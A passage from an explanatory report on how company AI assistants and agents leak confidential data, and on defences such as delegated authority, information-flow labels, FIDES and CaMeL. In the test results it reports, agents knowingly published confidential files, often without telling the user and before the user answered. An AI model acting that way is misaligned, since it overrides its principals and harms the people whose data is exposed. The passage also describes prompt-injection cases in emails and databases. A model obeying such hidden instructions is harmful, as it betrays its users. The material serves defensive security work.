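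Checking the incoming email for suspicious requests isn't enough either. As Bhatt and colleagues point out, Ana's manager could legitimately ask for the same revenue figure that an attacker wants. Whether the request is acceptable depends on who will receive the answer. Unless Ana agrees, the model never receives material that the email's sender may not read, so the rule works without determining whether the email is malicious.

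This protection makes the assistant less useful, though Bhatt and colleagues don't measure by how much. A customer who asks for a price has no permission to read the company's internal price list, so the assistant can't quote from it unless Ana agrees. It also can't suggest a meeting time from Ana's calendar if the calendar is private. Adding a recipient to an email can remove most of the material that would have improved the draft, as happens when Ana writes to both Ben and Dee.

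Asking for consent solves this only if Ana understands the request. The assistant has to show her the passage it wants to use and name the people who will receive the reply, because the date looks harmless in the draft alone. If it does this for every email, Ana may start agreeing without reading. The company must also decide whether Ana has the right to agree, since permission to read the payroll doesn't necessarily include permission to send it to somebody else.

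The company can avoid many of these requests by preparing material for particular audiences. It could publish a price list that customers may read and a version of Ana's calendar that shows only free times. The assistant could then answer the most common questions from outsiders without using private material.

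## Answers that combine permitted facts into protected ones

Filtering by permission can't prevent leaks by combination, in which the assistant works out a protected fact from files the user may read.

Suppose the company has grown and also lets all staff read room bookings, travel records and a list of jobs it has stopped recruiting for. The bookings show that Ana and Ben met the Leeds landlord twice in February. The travel records contain no trips to Leeds after 31 March. Every job on the list is in Leeds. When Chen asks what is changing next quarter, the assistant replies that the Leeds office will probably close at the end of March. This answer gives Chen the substance of the plan, d4, even though the assistant never opened it.

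Each record has an innocent explanation, since Ana and Ben might have been renewing the lease. The conclusion comes from putting the records together. Say that Chen starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance of a closure, and that each record is four times as likely if the office is closing as if it is staying open. If the records are otherwise independent, the odds of a closure become

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = \frac{64}{19},$$

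or a probability of about 77 per cent. One record alone would raise it only to 17 per cent, and two to 46 per cent.

### Whether the result is authorised

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* asks whether Chen, if allowed to read each of the documents $d_1, \dots, d_j$, may also receive the result $r$ of applying a function $f$ to them.

Under the rule for summaries, anyone who may read all the sources may also read an answer the system makes from them. The plan's owner would object because the answer reveals a fact they want to protect. Access lists can't settle this because they only protect files.

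*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* proposes three partial measures. A system can record which sources contributed to a result, restrict which sources a task may combine, and track how each result depends on earlier ones. For the third, the paper cites PCAS, a monitor that raised policy compliance from 48 to 93 per cent. But PCAS enforces policies that somebody has already written, so this figure doesn't show that PCAS would detect a dangerous combination nobody had listed.

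### Requests that split into harmless steps

The same paper cites two experiments as proof that this kind of inference is a practical threat. The originals support narrower claims.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, tested a system in which one model plans an office task and others carry out the steps. In 10 of 14 invented scenarios from finance, IT security and human resources, a routine-sounding request produced a plan whose steps looked harmless individually but together broke company policy.

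One of the six kinds of safety filter flagged 16 of the 42 steps, although the headline claim is that every step passed all six. That filter was unreliable, however, because it also flagged 7 of 24 steps in harmless tasks.

The 71 per cent mostly reflects scenarios that involved sending data outside the company or acting without approval, rather than inference from permitted data. Only three scenarios joined personnel records that the user was allowed to see separately. Two of those counted as successes, but in one of them the problem was already visible in a single step, which leaves one clear case like Chen's. Language models judged the plans on paper, and nobody ran the plans on real data.

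Ahad and colleagues recommend checking the whole plan before any step runs. Their checker, combined with a rule-based check on data flows, detected all ten successful attacks, but an attack counted as successful only if this checker had judged the plan unsafe, so the checker could not have missed one. It also approved all eight harmless plans, but a checker that wrongly blocked 31 per cent of harmless plans would still approve eight in a row about one time in twenty.

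A smaller planning model succeeded in only 36 per cent of the scenarios, partly because it failed to produce a plan in five of them. Of the nine plans it did produce, 56 per cent succeeded. This suggests that better planners may cause more of these violations, though nine plans are weak evidence.

### Linking anonymous interviews to people

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) examined the 125 interviews with scientists. Twenty-four of these interviews mentioned published work, and a model with web search linked six of them to particular publications. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

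Li confirmed the six by comparing the interviews with the publications in detail. Some of the publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee, while a paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities.

Other researchers have since studied the same interviews. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also confirmed six matches but could not tell whether they were the same six. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) repeated the search for 33 of the scientists and reports that the true success rate is uncertain because people have to check each match by hand. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covered all 1,250 interviews, and its first pass produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 of them (9.9 per cent). These candidates are not confirmed identities, so the firm evidence still covers only a handful of people.

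This matters to companies because one of the two combined sources was on the public web. If Dee publishes an anonymous staff survey internally, no access list can stop an assistant from comparing the answers with what employees have posted elsewhere.

An outsider can also infer a company's private information by combining an AI agent's web searches. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tests whether an observer can do this, using 1,001 research questions that an agent can answer only by alternating between company documents and web searches. Six open models frequently leaked information through their searches, and training a model only to do the task better made the leaks worse.

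### Leaks across cooperating agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) test this risk most directly in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*. They divided invented data among several agents so that no agent held anything sensitive. One might know customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. Combined, these records could show that a customer with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one.

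An attacking agent questioned the others one at a time. The researchers gave it a correct plan for what to ask, so the results estimate roughly how much could leak to an attacker who plans perfectly. The 119 scenarios included sensitive conclusions, which the agents were supposed to prevent, and harmless ones, which they were supposed to allow.

In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of sensitive conclusions that the attacker failed to reach, and the second is the percentage of harmless conclusions that were reached.

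| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| With a list of sensitive combinations | 36 / 76 | 34 / 67 | 76 / 64 |
| With the list and past questions | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
| Guessing what the questioner is after | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| Several votes by the same agent | 97 / 57 | 93 / 61 | 81 / 66 |
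| Votes by all agents, with shared history | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

With reasoning alone, Qwen stopped 31 per cent of the sensitive conclusions, but 31 per cent of the harmless ones also failed. For Gemini, both figures were 34 per cent. These agents evidently did not distinguish dangerous combinations from safe ones. GPT-5 distinguished them better without any special defence, so newer models may be better still.

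Having the agents guess the questioner's aim stopped most leaks but reduced the harmless work Gemini completed by 13 percentage points. Having all the agents vote, with a single objection blocking the answer, avoided most of that loss. But to vote, the agents have to pool their records of what the questioner has asked and received. This gathers the scattered pieces of information in one place, which also needs protection.

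The data was in neat tables that an attacker could match by customer number. Company documents are messier, so inferences from them are harder to complete but also harder for a defender to foresee.

### How far the database comparison holds

Chen's case looks much like the inference problem that database researchers studied. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* accepts the comparison in principle, because permitted accesses can combine to reveal forbidden information in both settings, but argues that database controls such as query auditing and added noise do not carry over directly. Those methods assumed statistical questions about fixed data, while an agent reasons in ordinary language over varied sources that keep changing.

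Query auditing, which checks what a user could deduce from earlier answers, is harder when the sources are free text. For salary totals the check is arithmetic, but no one can list everything a user might conclude from a room booking. New documents can also make an approved answer unsafe. On Monday the auditor might approve an answer about travel, and on Tuesday a vacancy list might appear that lets the user infer the protected fact.

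When an assistant queries a database, the old problem remains almost unchanged. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied six systems that turn ordinary questions into database queries, including commercial products from Databricks and Google. They found that such systems check each request separately and don't track what a user has learned over a session, so an attacker can still subtract one permitted total from another. *SAFENLIDB* (2025) also lists this kind of subtraction among the attacks on plain-language database interfaces. Wang and colleagues add that agents reading only unstructured text don't expose the same channel. A company whose assistant can query the payroll database should therefore use the established controls for that database, whatever it does about documents.

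Noise also works better for numbers than for statements such as "the Leeds office will close", which can't be made only slightly wrong. *Typed Federated Artifacts for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes a method that lets organisations share what their agents have learned about tools. The method adds noise to usage counts and success rates, which gives them a formal privacy guarantee, but the paper claims no such guarantee for the accompanying text. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (2026) describes a method that can add noise when choosing between candidate summaries of a private text. The paper doesn't claim differential privacy for the finished text, because the candidates themselves come from the private original.

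Noise can be useful for text. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists several retrieval systems that apply differential privacy to words, names, search results or generated answers, and notes that such protections often make a system slower or less useful. Noise in the assistant's answer would not help in Chen's case, because Chen is allowed to open all three records and could look up whatever the noise hid.

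The Chinese Wall is easier to apply to AI models because it depends only on which files a person has opened, so software can enforce it without predicting what anyone might deduce. The company can also reclassify a source, for example by hiding the list of frozen vacancies from salespeople. Both controls have the same drawbacks here as in databases.

The objection in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies to controls that must calculate what can be inferred from a free-text answer. It doesn't apply to controls that only track or restrict access.

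### Four possible remedies

The same paper rated ten kinds of existing mechanism on whether they limit what an agent can learn by combining sources. Eight did not limit it at all. The other two, records of where data came from and information-flow control (which attaches labels to data and to everything derived from it), offered partial coverage. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) are more optimistic about information-flow control and call it the only mechanism they surveyed that covers both combination across steps and inference across sessions.

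The labels permit Chen's access to all three records, so labels alone would also permit Chen to see an answer derived from them. To block that answer, the company needs an additional rule about the combination, and there are four main ways to write one.

| Remedy | Who must know the secret | What a refusal reveals | Legitimate work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List forbidden combinations | Whoever writes the list | That these sources matter together | Any other use of the same combination |
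| Limit what each person collects over time | Nobody for a simple count, the rule's author for a targeted limit | With a targeted limit, that the last piece mattered | Work by people who need many sources |
| Compare the answer with protected facts | The checker | Possibly that the answer was right | Answers that merely resemble the secret |
| Limit the number of sources per task | Nobody | Only that the task was too broad | Most work that draws on many files |

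#### Listing combinations

Some combinations of records are dangerous regardless of what the records contain. One policy in Ahad and colleagues' scenarios restricts reports that join salary, performance and disciplinary records for each employee. An administrator can write that rule without knowing anything about a particular employee.

The Leeds closure is different, because only somebody who knew about the plan would think to list room bookings, travel and vacancies together. The company also cannot review every combination of sources, since 200 sources form more than 1.3 million sets of three.

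The list can also reveal the secret. Anyone who encounters a rule against combining Leeds bookings with Leeds vacancies can infer that something is happening in Leeds. The company should apply the rule to every office, but this blocks more work. For instance, a facilities manager who plans desk space needs to know both how full the rooms are and how many people the company is about to hire, so an exception for that role would help.

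Ordinary software should enforce the list. In Patil and colleagues' tests, simply giving the list to the agents hardly improved protection for Qwen or Gemini.

#### Limiting what people collect

A limit based on history would let Chen see any two of the three records but refuse the last. This leaves Chen at 46 per cent in the example above, and a targeted refusal raises the figure by showing that the third record matters. A limit based on a plain count reveals less, but it also stops people who have no interest in Leeds.

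The history has to include files Chen opens directly as well as those the assistant reads. Otherwise Chen can get two records from the assistant and open the third directly. The history can't include what a colleague tells Chen in conversation.

Adding past questions to the list of combinations raised the share of sensitive conclusions that GPT-5 stopped from 76 to 92 per cent, with no real loss of harmless work, but lowered Qwen's share from 36 to 30 per cent. Keeping a history is therefore not enough if the component that reads it reasons poorly.

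#### Checking answers against the secret

The company could give the restructuring plan to a separate checker, which would block any answer that discloses the plan's contents. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a similar check, in which a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed output and approves the output only if the two are unrelated in meaning.

Searching answers only for explicit statements of protected facts would miss facts that can be inferred. *InferPriv* (2026) tested assistants that remember personal details about their users. A second model read only the assistant's reply to somebody else and tried to guess a sensitive detail about the user. The detail could be inferred from replies substantially more often than it was stated outright.

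Comparing meanings catches more, but it creates a new leak. Suppose the checker blocks 90 per cent of true statements about closures and 5 per cent of false ones. A block is then 18 times as likely if the statement is true. Chen no longer needs the three records and can ask for a draft notice announcing that Leeds will close. If the checker blocks the draft, Chen's estimate rises from 5 per cent to about 49 per cent, a higher figure than two of the records give together. Chen can then repeat the test for every other office.

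The checker replaces the leak from combining permitted facts with a leak through the plan's influence on Chen's answers. The plan had no effect on those answers before the checker was added, but it now determines which ones get through, and this violates non-interference.

Although the auditing calculation doesn't work here, the system should still follow the remedy from query auditing and decide, without consulting the secret, whether to refuse. It could block predictions about the future of any office, whether or not it is closing. The checker then doesn't need to see the plan, and a refusal reveals nothing about Leeds. However, Chen also can't get help with a harmless question about whether Bristol is likely to expand.

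#### Limiting the number of sources

Administrators can cap the number of sources an assistant uses per task without identifying which information is secret, and refusals depend only on the count. But the cap also removes much of the assistant's value, because a useful briefing on one customer might draw on a contract, invoices, support requests and recent emails.

Chen can get around the cap by asking two questions and combining the answers. The company would also have to define what counts as a source, because a single weekly newsletter could mention the bookings, the travel and the vacancies. A cap makes most sense for a few sensitive collections, where users rarely need to combine more than two.

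#### Leaving something out

Any of these remedies may produce a partial answer instead of a refusal. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* gives the example of an analyst who asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The system can read the deal documents but not a restricted memo about a possible further liability. The paper argues that the system may give the analyst a partial summary but must not present it as complete.

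This is right, because the analyst could otherwise badly overvalue the company. But telling the analyst that the system withheld something relevant to liabilities suggests that a hidden liability exists. The system can instead state on every summary that the summary covers only the sources the reader may open. This warns the analyst without revealing whether the memo exists.

### When a correct inference is a violation

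Whether linking an interview to a scientist breaks a promise depends on what participants were told, though the technical result is the same either way. Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw interviews, and it called the removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". On that view, the linking breaks no promise. Li points out that the full consent process is not public and that the interview script for the general workforce assured people that nobody would attribute their answers to them personally.

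Lahjouji and Colaco describe a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. In this theory, whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who sends the information, who receives it and the norms of the setting, as well as on whether the information is secret.

There is a good case that Chen's answer broke no rules. Employees routinely draw conclusions from what they see at work, and no company can forbid that. If three records open to all staff together reveal the closure, the company has more or less announced it. Treating every correct guess as a breach would also make it risky to let an assistant analyse anything.

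However, Chen asked a broad question and was not looking for the closure. The company's own assistant assembled the evidence and stated the conclusion, as it would for any employee who asked. People may also take its answer as coming from the company. Someone in the Leeds office could learn from the assistant that their job is at risk before Ana has told them.

Both arguments assume that the inference is correct, but correctness is a poor test for whether to restrict an answer. If the assistant had wrongly predicted that Bristol would close, the staff there would have been just as upset. A control that reacts only to correct predictions also reveals that they are correct.

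A better test is whether the company had already barred its assistant from discussing the subject with that audience. For instance, the company could let the assistant show salespeople any record they are allowed to read but bar it from predicting closures, redundancies or mergers. The assistant's answer to Chen would break that rule whether or not Leeds closes, but Chen's own conclusion from the same three records would not. If the company also wants to prevent Chen from drawing that conclusion, it has to restrict one of the records, because no control on the assistant stops Chen from opening all three.

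## Limiting what agents with broad data access can pass on

Filtering a search by permission works well when one person asks a question and reads the answer, but an agent is harder to control. It chooses each search after reading the results of the last one, so nobody can list in advance which files a task will open. It may save notes and use them weeks later for somebody else. It can also hand work to other agents and write emails, shared documents and chat messages that other people read.

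As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, the person who makes the request, the program that chooses the action, the account that holds the permission and the service that carries out the action may all be different. The company has to decide whose permissions apply.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

Suppose Dee wants to know how many people will leave the payroll this spring and asks the company's agent for a summary of the restructuring plan, d4. Dee has permission to read only the handbook and the payroll file.

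The agent has a service account, an account that doesn't belong to any employee. To make the agent useful to everyone, an administrator has put this account on the access lists of all five files. The agent requests d4, the file server finds the agent's account on the list and sends the file, and the agent summarises it for Dee. Dee has now learned about the Leeds closure, although no program has malfunctioned.

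This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program has more authority than the person it works for and uses it to do something that person isn't allowed to do. Dee didn't have to trick the agent or even know that the plan was restricted.

The company could instruct the agent to refuse such requests, but then a language model decides who gets access. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites a test of the permission system in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In deliberately ambiguous situations, the system failed to flag 81 per cent of the actions it should have stopped.

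With delegated authority, the agent instead acts with permission that it holds on behalf of a particular user. Its request to the file server identifies Dee as well as the agent, and the server releases only the files that both may read:

$$F = F_{\text{agent}} \cap F_{\text{user}}.$$

For Dee, $F$ contains d1 and d5, so the server refuses to send d4 whatever the agent decides.

Delegated authority does much less for Ana, who may read everything. If Ana asks the agent to answer a customer's question about prices, the agent can also open the payroll, and hidden instructions in the customer's email might persuade it to do so. The company can prevent this with a permission that covers only the task, in this case reading the price list and replying to that customer. The agent can then read only

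$$F = F_{\text{agent}} \cap F_{\text{user}} \cap F_{\text{task}}.$$

| | Service account | Delegated authority | Permission for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files the agent can read for Dee | All five | d1 and d5 | Those of d1 and d5 that the task needs |
| Files the agent can read for Ana | All five | All five | Those the task needs |
| Works when no user is present | Yes | Only if a user has authorised it beforehand | Only if somebody has authorised the task beforehand |
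| Main weakness | Confused deputy | A mistake can expose everything the user may read | Somebody has to define the task |

Defining each task by hand would take too long. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes PAuth, a system that works out from the user's request which actions each service should expect. In its tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and raised a warning for every injected attack. Such a system has to set the limits before the agent reads any emails or files, or the customer's email could influence what the agent is allowed to do. It is also poorly suited to open-ended research, because neither Ana nor the software can predict which files will be relevant.

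Some jobs, such as an overnight report, need a service account because they run when nobody is logged in. The company can still keep that account off the access lists of files the report doesn't need. A service account also makes it harder to tell who was responsible for opening a file if the server's log records only that "the agent" opened it.

### How permissions widen between agents

A user's permissions can stop applying when one agent hands work to another. Suppose Dee's assistant uses Dee's permissions, so it can't open the restructuring plan. It asks a planning agent for help. That agent reads the plan through its own service account and sends back a summary, which the assistant shows to Dee. The planning agent has become a confused deputy, using its own access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

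The EAIR tests covered this situation by varying whether the requester's identity travelled with the delegated task. Sending the identity is necessary, but the second agent's file server also has to enforce it. Each handover should pass on the same permissions or fewer:

$$P_{\text{user}} \supseteq P_{\text{assistant}} \supseteq P_{\text{planning agent}}.$$

Signed tokens, which prove to a service what their holder may do, can enforce this rule. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* describes a design in which each agent adds an entry to the token before passing it on. Agents can't change earlier entries, so they can add restrictions but can't remove existing ones. Checking a token took 0.049 milliseconds, and the software rejected all 600 attempted attacks.

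Permissions can also widen when one agent serves several people. If the planning agent holds tokens from Ana and Dee, it must use each token only for that person's task. Otherwise it could open the plan with Ana's token and use the contents in its answer to Dee.

Narrowing permissions at each handover limits what the agents can read, but not where they send the results. Ana's assistant could ask a payroll agent for salary figures that Ana is allowed to see, then post them in the sales channel. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes access control as a gate that only allows or denies an agent's access to a resource. The company needs another control on what the agent does with the data once it has access.

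### Labels that travel with the data

An information-flow label is a tag that lists who may receive a piece of data, and it travels with the data and everything derived from it. A file's label can be taken directly from its access list. When an agent combines two pieces of data, such as by summarizing them together, only people allowed to receive both may receive the result.

Suppose Ben asks the agent for a note on Leeds prices after the closure:

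1. The agent reads the price list, d3, which has the label {Ana, Ben, Chen}.
2. It reads the restructuring plan, d4, which has the label {Ana, Ben}. Anything the model writes from now on could depend on both files, so the label on its working text becomes

   $$\{\text{Ana, Ben, Chen}\} \cap \{\text{Ana, Ben}\} = \{\text{Ana, Ben}\}.$$

3. The agent writes the note, which inherits the label {Ana, Ben}.
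4. Before the agent sends the note anywhere, ordinary software looks up everyone who can read the destination. An email to Ana passes. A post in the sales channel fails, because Chen reads that channel and isn't on the label.
5. If the agent saves the note in its memory, the label stays attached. When Chen asks a question next month, the system can't use the note in the answer.

The check is $U \subseteq \ell$, where $U$ is the audience and $\ell$ is the label. It doesn't depend on what the note contains. A label check would have stopped the reply in the attack that disguised revenue of $7 million as a meeting on 7 May, because the date was derived from a figure the outsider was not allowed to read.

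The rule that limits an assistant to files every recipient may read applies the same comparison before retrieval. This works for an email whose recipients are already known, but an agent might decide whom to write to only after reading the files.

Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. An email from a stranger is untrusted, and so is anything the agent derives from it. A trust check can then block a payment or outgoing message if untrusted text may have influenced the agent's decision to send it. This stops an outsider's hidden instructions from triggering an action, while the audience check limits the damage when the agent makes a mistake on its own.

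### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that applies both kinds of label. In that design, the program around the language model runs the checks before each action. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* objects that FIDES leaves enforcement to the model, which does not match this description.

Once a simple agent with labels reads the restructuring plan, everything it writes afterwards is restricted to Ana and Ben, even an unrelated email to Chen. FIDES avoids this by hiding restricted data from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns the restructuring plan, FIDES can store the text in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can then ask a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the text. The summary goes into another variable with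 the label {Ana, Ben}. The planning model can send that variable to Ana without reading it, so it can still write to Chen afterwards.

The method works less well when the next step depends on what a file contains. In those cases, the planning model can request a restricted answer, such as yes or no, instead of the full text.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to inject. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no checks, an ordinary agent carried out 152 injected tasks. FIDES carried out 21 with its checks off and none with them on. The ordinary agent also carried out none with the same checks, so hiding data mainly affected how much legitimate work the agent could still do. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

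| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The simple averages are 84 per cent for the ordinary agent without checks, 42 per cent for the same agent with checks, and 50 per cent for FIDES. FIDES recovered only part of the performance lost to the checks. Some of the loss was intentional, because several banking tasks told the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the trust check forbids. Other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are old, so a current model would probably lose less.

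These results are better evidence about injected instructions than about a colleague like Dee. The experiment hid untrusted data from the planning model, but not confidential data that was trusted. AgentDojo also has no access lists, so the researchers had to infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients.

By default, FIDES also doesn't check the reply to the user, on the assumption that the user may see whatever the agent reads. This is usually true with delegated authority but false with a service account, where FIDES in its default form would give Dee the summary of d4. Costa and colleagues note that the system can check replies too, and a company with a shared agent should turn that check on.

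FIDES's formal guarantee is weaker than non-interference. It covers data that the agent copies or transforms into a message, but not what people can infer from the agent's choice of actions. Suppose Ben tells the agent to read the plan and, if any office is closing, to send that office's sales contact a standard reminder to update the customer list. The reminder contains nothing from the plan, but Chen could infer something about its contents from receiving the reminder. Costa and colleagues argue that full non-interference would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read anything secret could take almost no action that others can see.

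### CaMeL and later work

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, without tools, reads the emails and files and returns values for the program to use. An instruction hidden in an email can't add a step, because the program already exists when the second model reads the email. The software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from and checks each action against the company's rules before taking it.

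Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks to measure how much each part contributes. In 97 of 144 combinations of task and attack, the program had no step that the attacker could exploit. For instance, a program that summarises recent payments never calls the tool for making one. In the other 47 combinations, security depended on the rule checks. Attacks on one model succeeded in 138 of 141 such runs when the checks were off. Turning them on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed only about half as many tasks.

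The same paper found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program starts with a public note that reads "Leeds is closing" and changes it only if the restructuring plan shows that the office will stay open. CaMeL restricts the note if the program changes it. If the office is closing, the program does not change the note, so it stays public and the program can send it to Chen.

Garby and colleagues built an agent without this gap and proved its security properties with the proof checker Lean. It completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and it failed in two of 1,296 runs under attack. Both failures came from one task, in which the user told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified and the attacker had replaced the file. The agent achieves these results by letting the plan accept a particular piece of untrusted data for a particular purpose.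 The proof shows that relaxing trust in this way doesn't weaken the limits on who may read confidential data.

CaMeL's protection can also fail between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a summary of job applicants over Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents treated the database text as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

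Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately and keeps the record of where the data came from. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of tasks the agents completed, but only modestly with the strongest models. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's rules about data, so an audience check on the outgoing email might also have caught the attack in the applicant example.

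*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the design trusts the user's opening request. If Dee pastes a stranger's email into the request, the planning model treats the stranger's instructions as Dee's.

### Why labels grow stricter

Combining labels can only remove readers. In the four-person company, an agent that has read the restructuring plan and the payroll can write only to Ana, because nobody else may read both. If it keeps what it has read in memory, it stays restricted the next day even if its new task has nothing to do with either file, which researchers call label creep.

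The system restricts so much because it cannot trace which parts of the input a model used. After reading all five files, the agent might write a sentence that comes entirely from the handbook, but the system must treat it as influenced by the payroll. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied FIDES's rules to AgentDojo's own GPT-4o agent, which completed 33.2 per cent of its tasks, compared with 83.7 per cent under AgentDojo's built-in defence alone. Under a looser policy based on where data came from, it completed 62.5 per cent.

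In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how far a better arrangement of agents could reduce label creep. In most of their experiments, each task had 20 steps, which they divided among several agents. Some steps brought in sensitive data, and any agent that received it stayed restricted from then on. They measured the share of steps that ran under a restriction.

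Sending everything through one coordinating agent was the worst arrangement, because the coordinator collects every label and passes it on. With five agents and four sensitive steps, the share of steps restricted was about 5 percentage points higher than with direct links. Assigning the sensitive steps to a few dedicated agents helped in every arrangement. Using more agents also helped, but it gave the company more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190.

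Even the best arrangement left many steps restricted. The simulation used no language model and only two levels of sensitivity, so its percentages don't predict what a real company would lose. But the rule itself makes some restriction unavoidable, because an agent that has to combine the price list with the restructuring plan can't write the result to Chen under any arrangement.

### What controlled release requires

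Sometimes the agent can avoid the restriction by starting a new session and using only files the recipient may read. Costa and colleagues describe an automatic version, in which software finds the inputs that influenced an answer and regenerates it from only those inputs.

When Chen needs something that actually comes from the plan, somebody has to approve an exception, which security researchers call declassification. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), release rules specify what a system may release, who may release it, where and when. For example, Ana might let the agent give the sales team the Leeds closing date, but no other detail of the plan, once she has told the Leeds staff.

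The decision also has to come from Ana, not from something the agent has read. An email containing the words "Ana has approved this" is untrusted data, so the system shouldn't accept it as approval.

FIDES offers a more automatic exception for short answers. Its rules can let a yes-or-no answer through because it carries too little information to contain a malicious instruction. But a yes-or-no answer can still reveal a secret, such as whether the Leeds office is closing, which Ana wants to protect. Several such answers together can reveal more. If a salary is a whole number of thousands below 200,000, eight well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, because they can distinguish $2^8 = 256$ values.

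A language model could approve releases instead. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each restricted word influenced the output and then has a model allow or deny the action. This may avoid rejecting many harmless messages, but the final decision again depends on judgement. *Agent libOS* uses such models only to block an action or refer it to somebody else, never to permit one. That is the better use for payroll data, because a mistaken release can't be undone and is worse than the delay caused by a mistaken refusal.

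### Disclosures in tests and products

In November 2026 the data security company Cyberhaven tested what agents do when they are allowed to both read confidential files and publish. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), five models had to write and publish a report on six months of product performance in a simulated company. They had access to internal documents, including customer data and board papers marked confidential. Confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs.

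Three models with downloadable weights disclosed confidential information in 57 of 60 runs, leaving 30 disclosures in 40 runs for the other two models. In 16 of those 57 runs, the agent made entire confidential files public. The agents often recognised during the task that the information was confidential and published it anyway. The prompts had explicitly asked for confidentiality, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (*資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密*, 2026).

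Asking the user for approval didn't help much. The simulated user always told the agent to use its own judgement, so the test can't show whether a careful person would have stopped the leaks. But in 69 of the 87 cases the agent never mentioned the confidential material to the user, and in 54 it published before the user replied. An approval step therefore needs software that holds the message until a person answers and doesn't rely on the agent to identify sensitive material.

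Cyberhaven has a commercial interest in these results because it launched a product for securing agents' data on 5 November, the same month as the test (Cyberhaven, 2026), although it did not include that product in the experiment. The researchers used automated grading for most runs. People reviewed 29 runs, confirmed a disclosure in all 29 and agreed with the detailed grading in 26. The test covered one invented company and one task that made the mistake very likely, so 87 per cent is not an estimate of how often agents leak data in real companies. The test is good evidence that marking files as confidential and telling an agent to respect the marking is not a dependable control.

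An audience check would have blocked these disclosures, because the label on a board paper doesn't list the public among its permitted readers. It would also have blocked the whole report once the agent had read a board paper, even if the report used only public figures. For a task like this, the company should not give the agent access to the board papers.

Other research also suggests that agents can leak data while handling ordinary requests. LeadDev reports a study of company agents in which higher task completion often came with more privacy violations. In one case, an agent negotiating a software renewal gave the vendor appropriate facts about current usage, but also details the vendor should not have received. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Korean and Singaporean AI Safety Institutes, also used harmless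 requests because earlier research had concentrated on attacks.

Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot could expose data to attackers through users who were entitled to it, which a check on those users' own permissions can't prevent. EchoLeak, which security researchers disclosed in June 2025, let an email from outside a company make Copilot give the sender information that only the recipient could read, even if the recipient clicked nothing. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers. Underhill (2026) reports in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* that SearchLeak could have let an attacker steal sensitive Copilot data after a single click.

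### Deciding what access to grant

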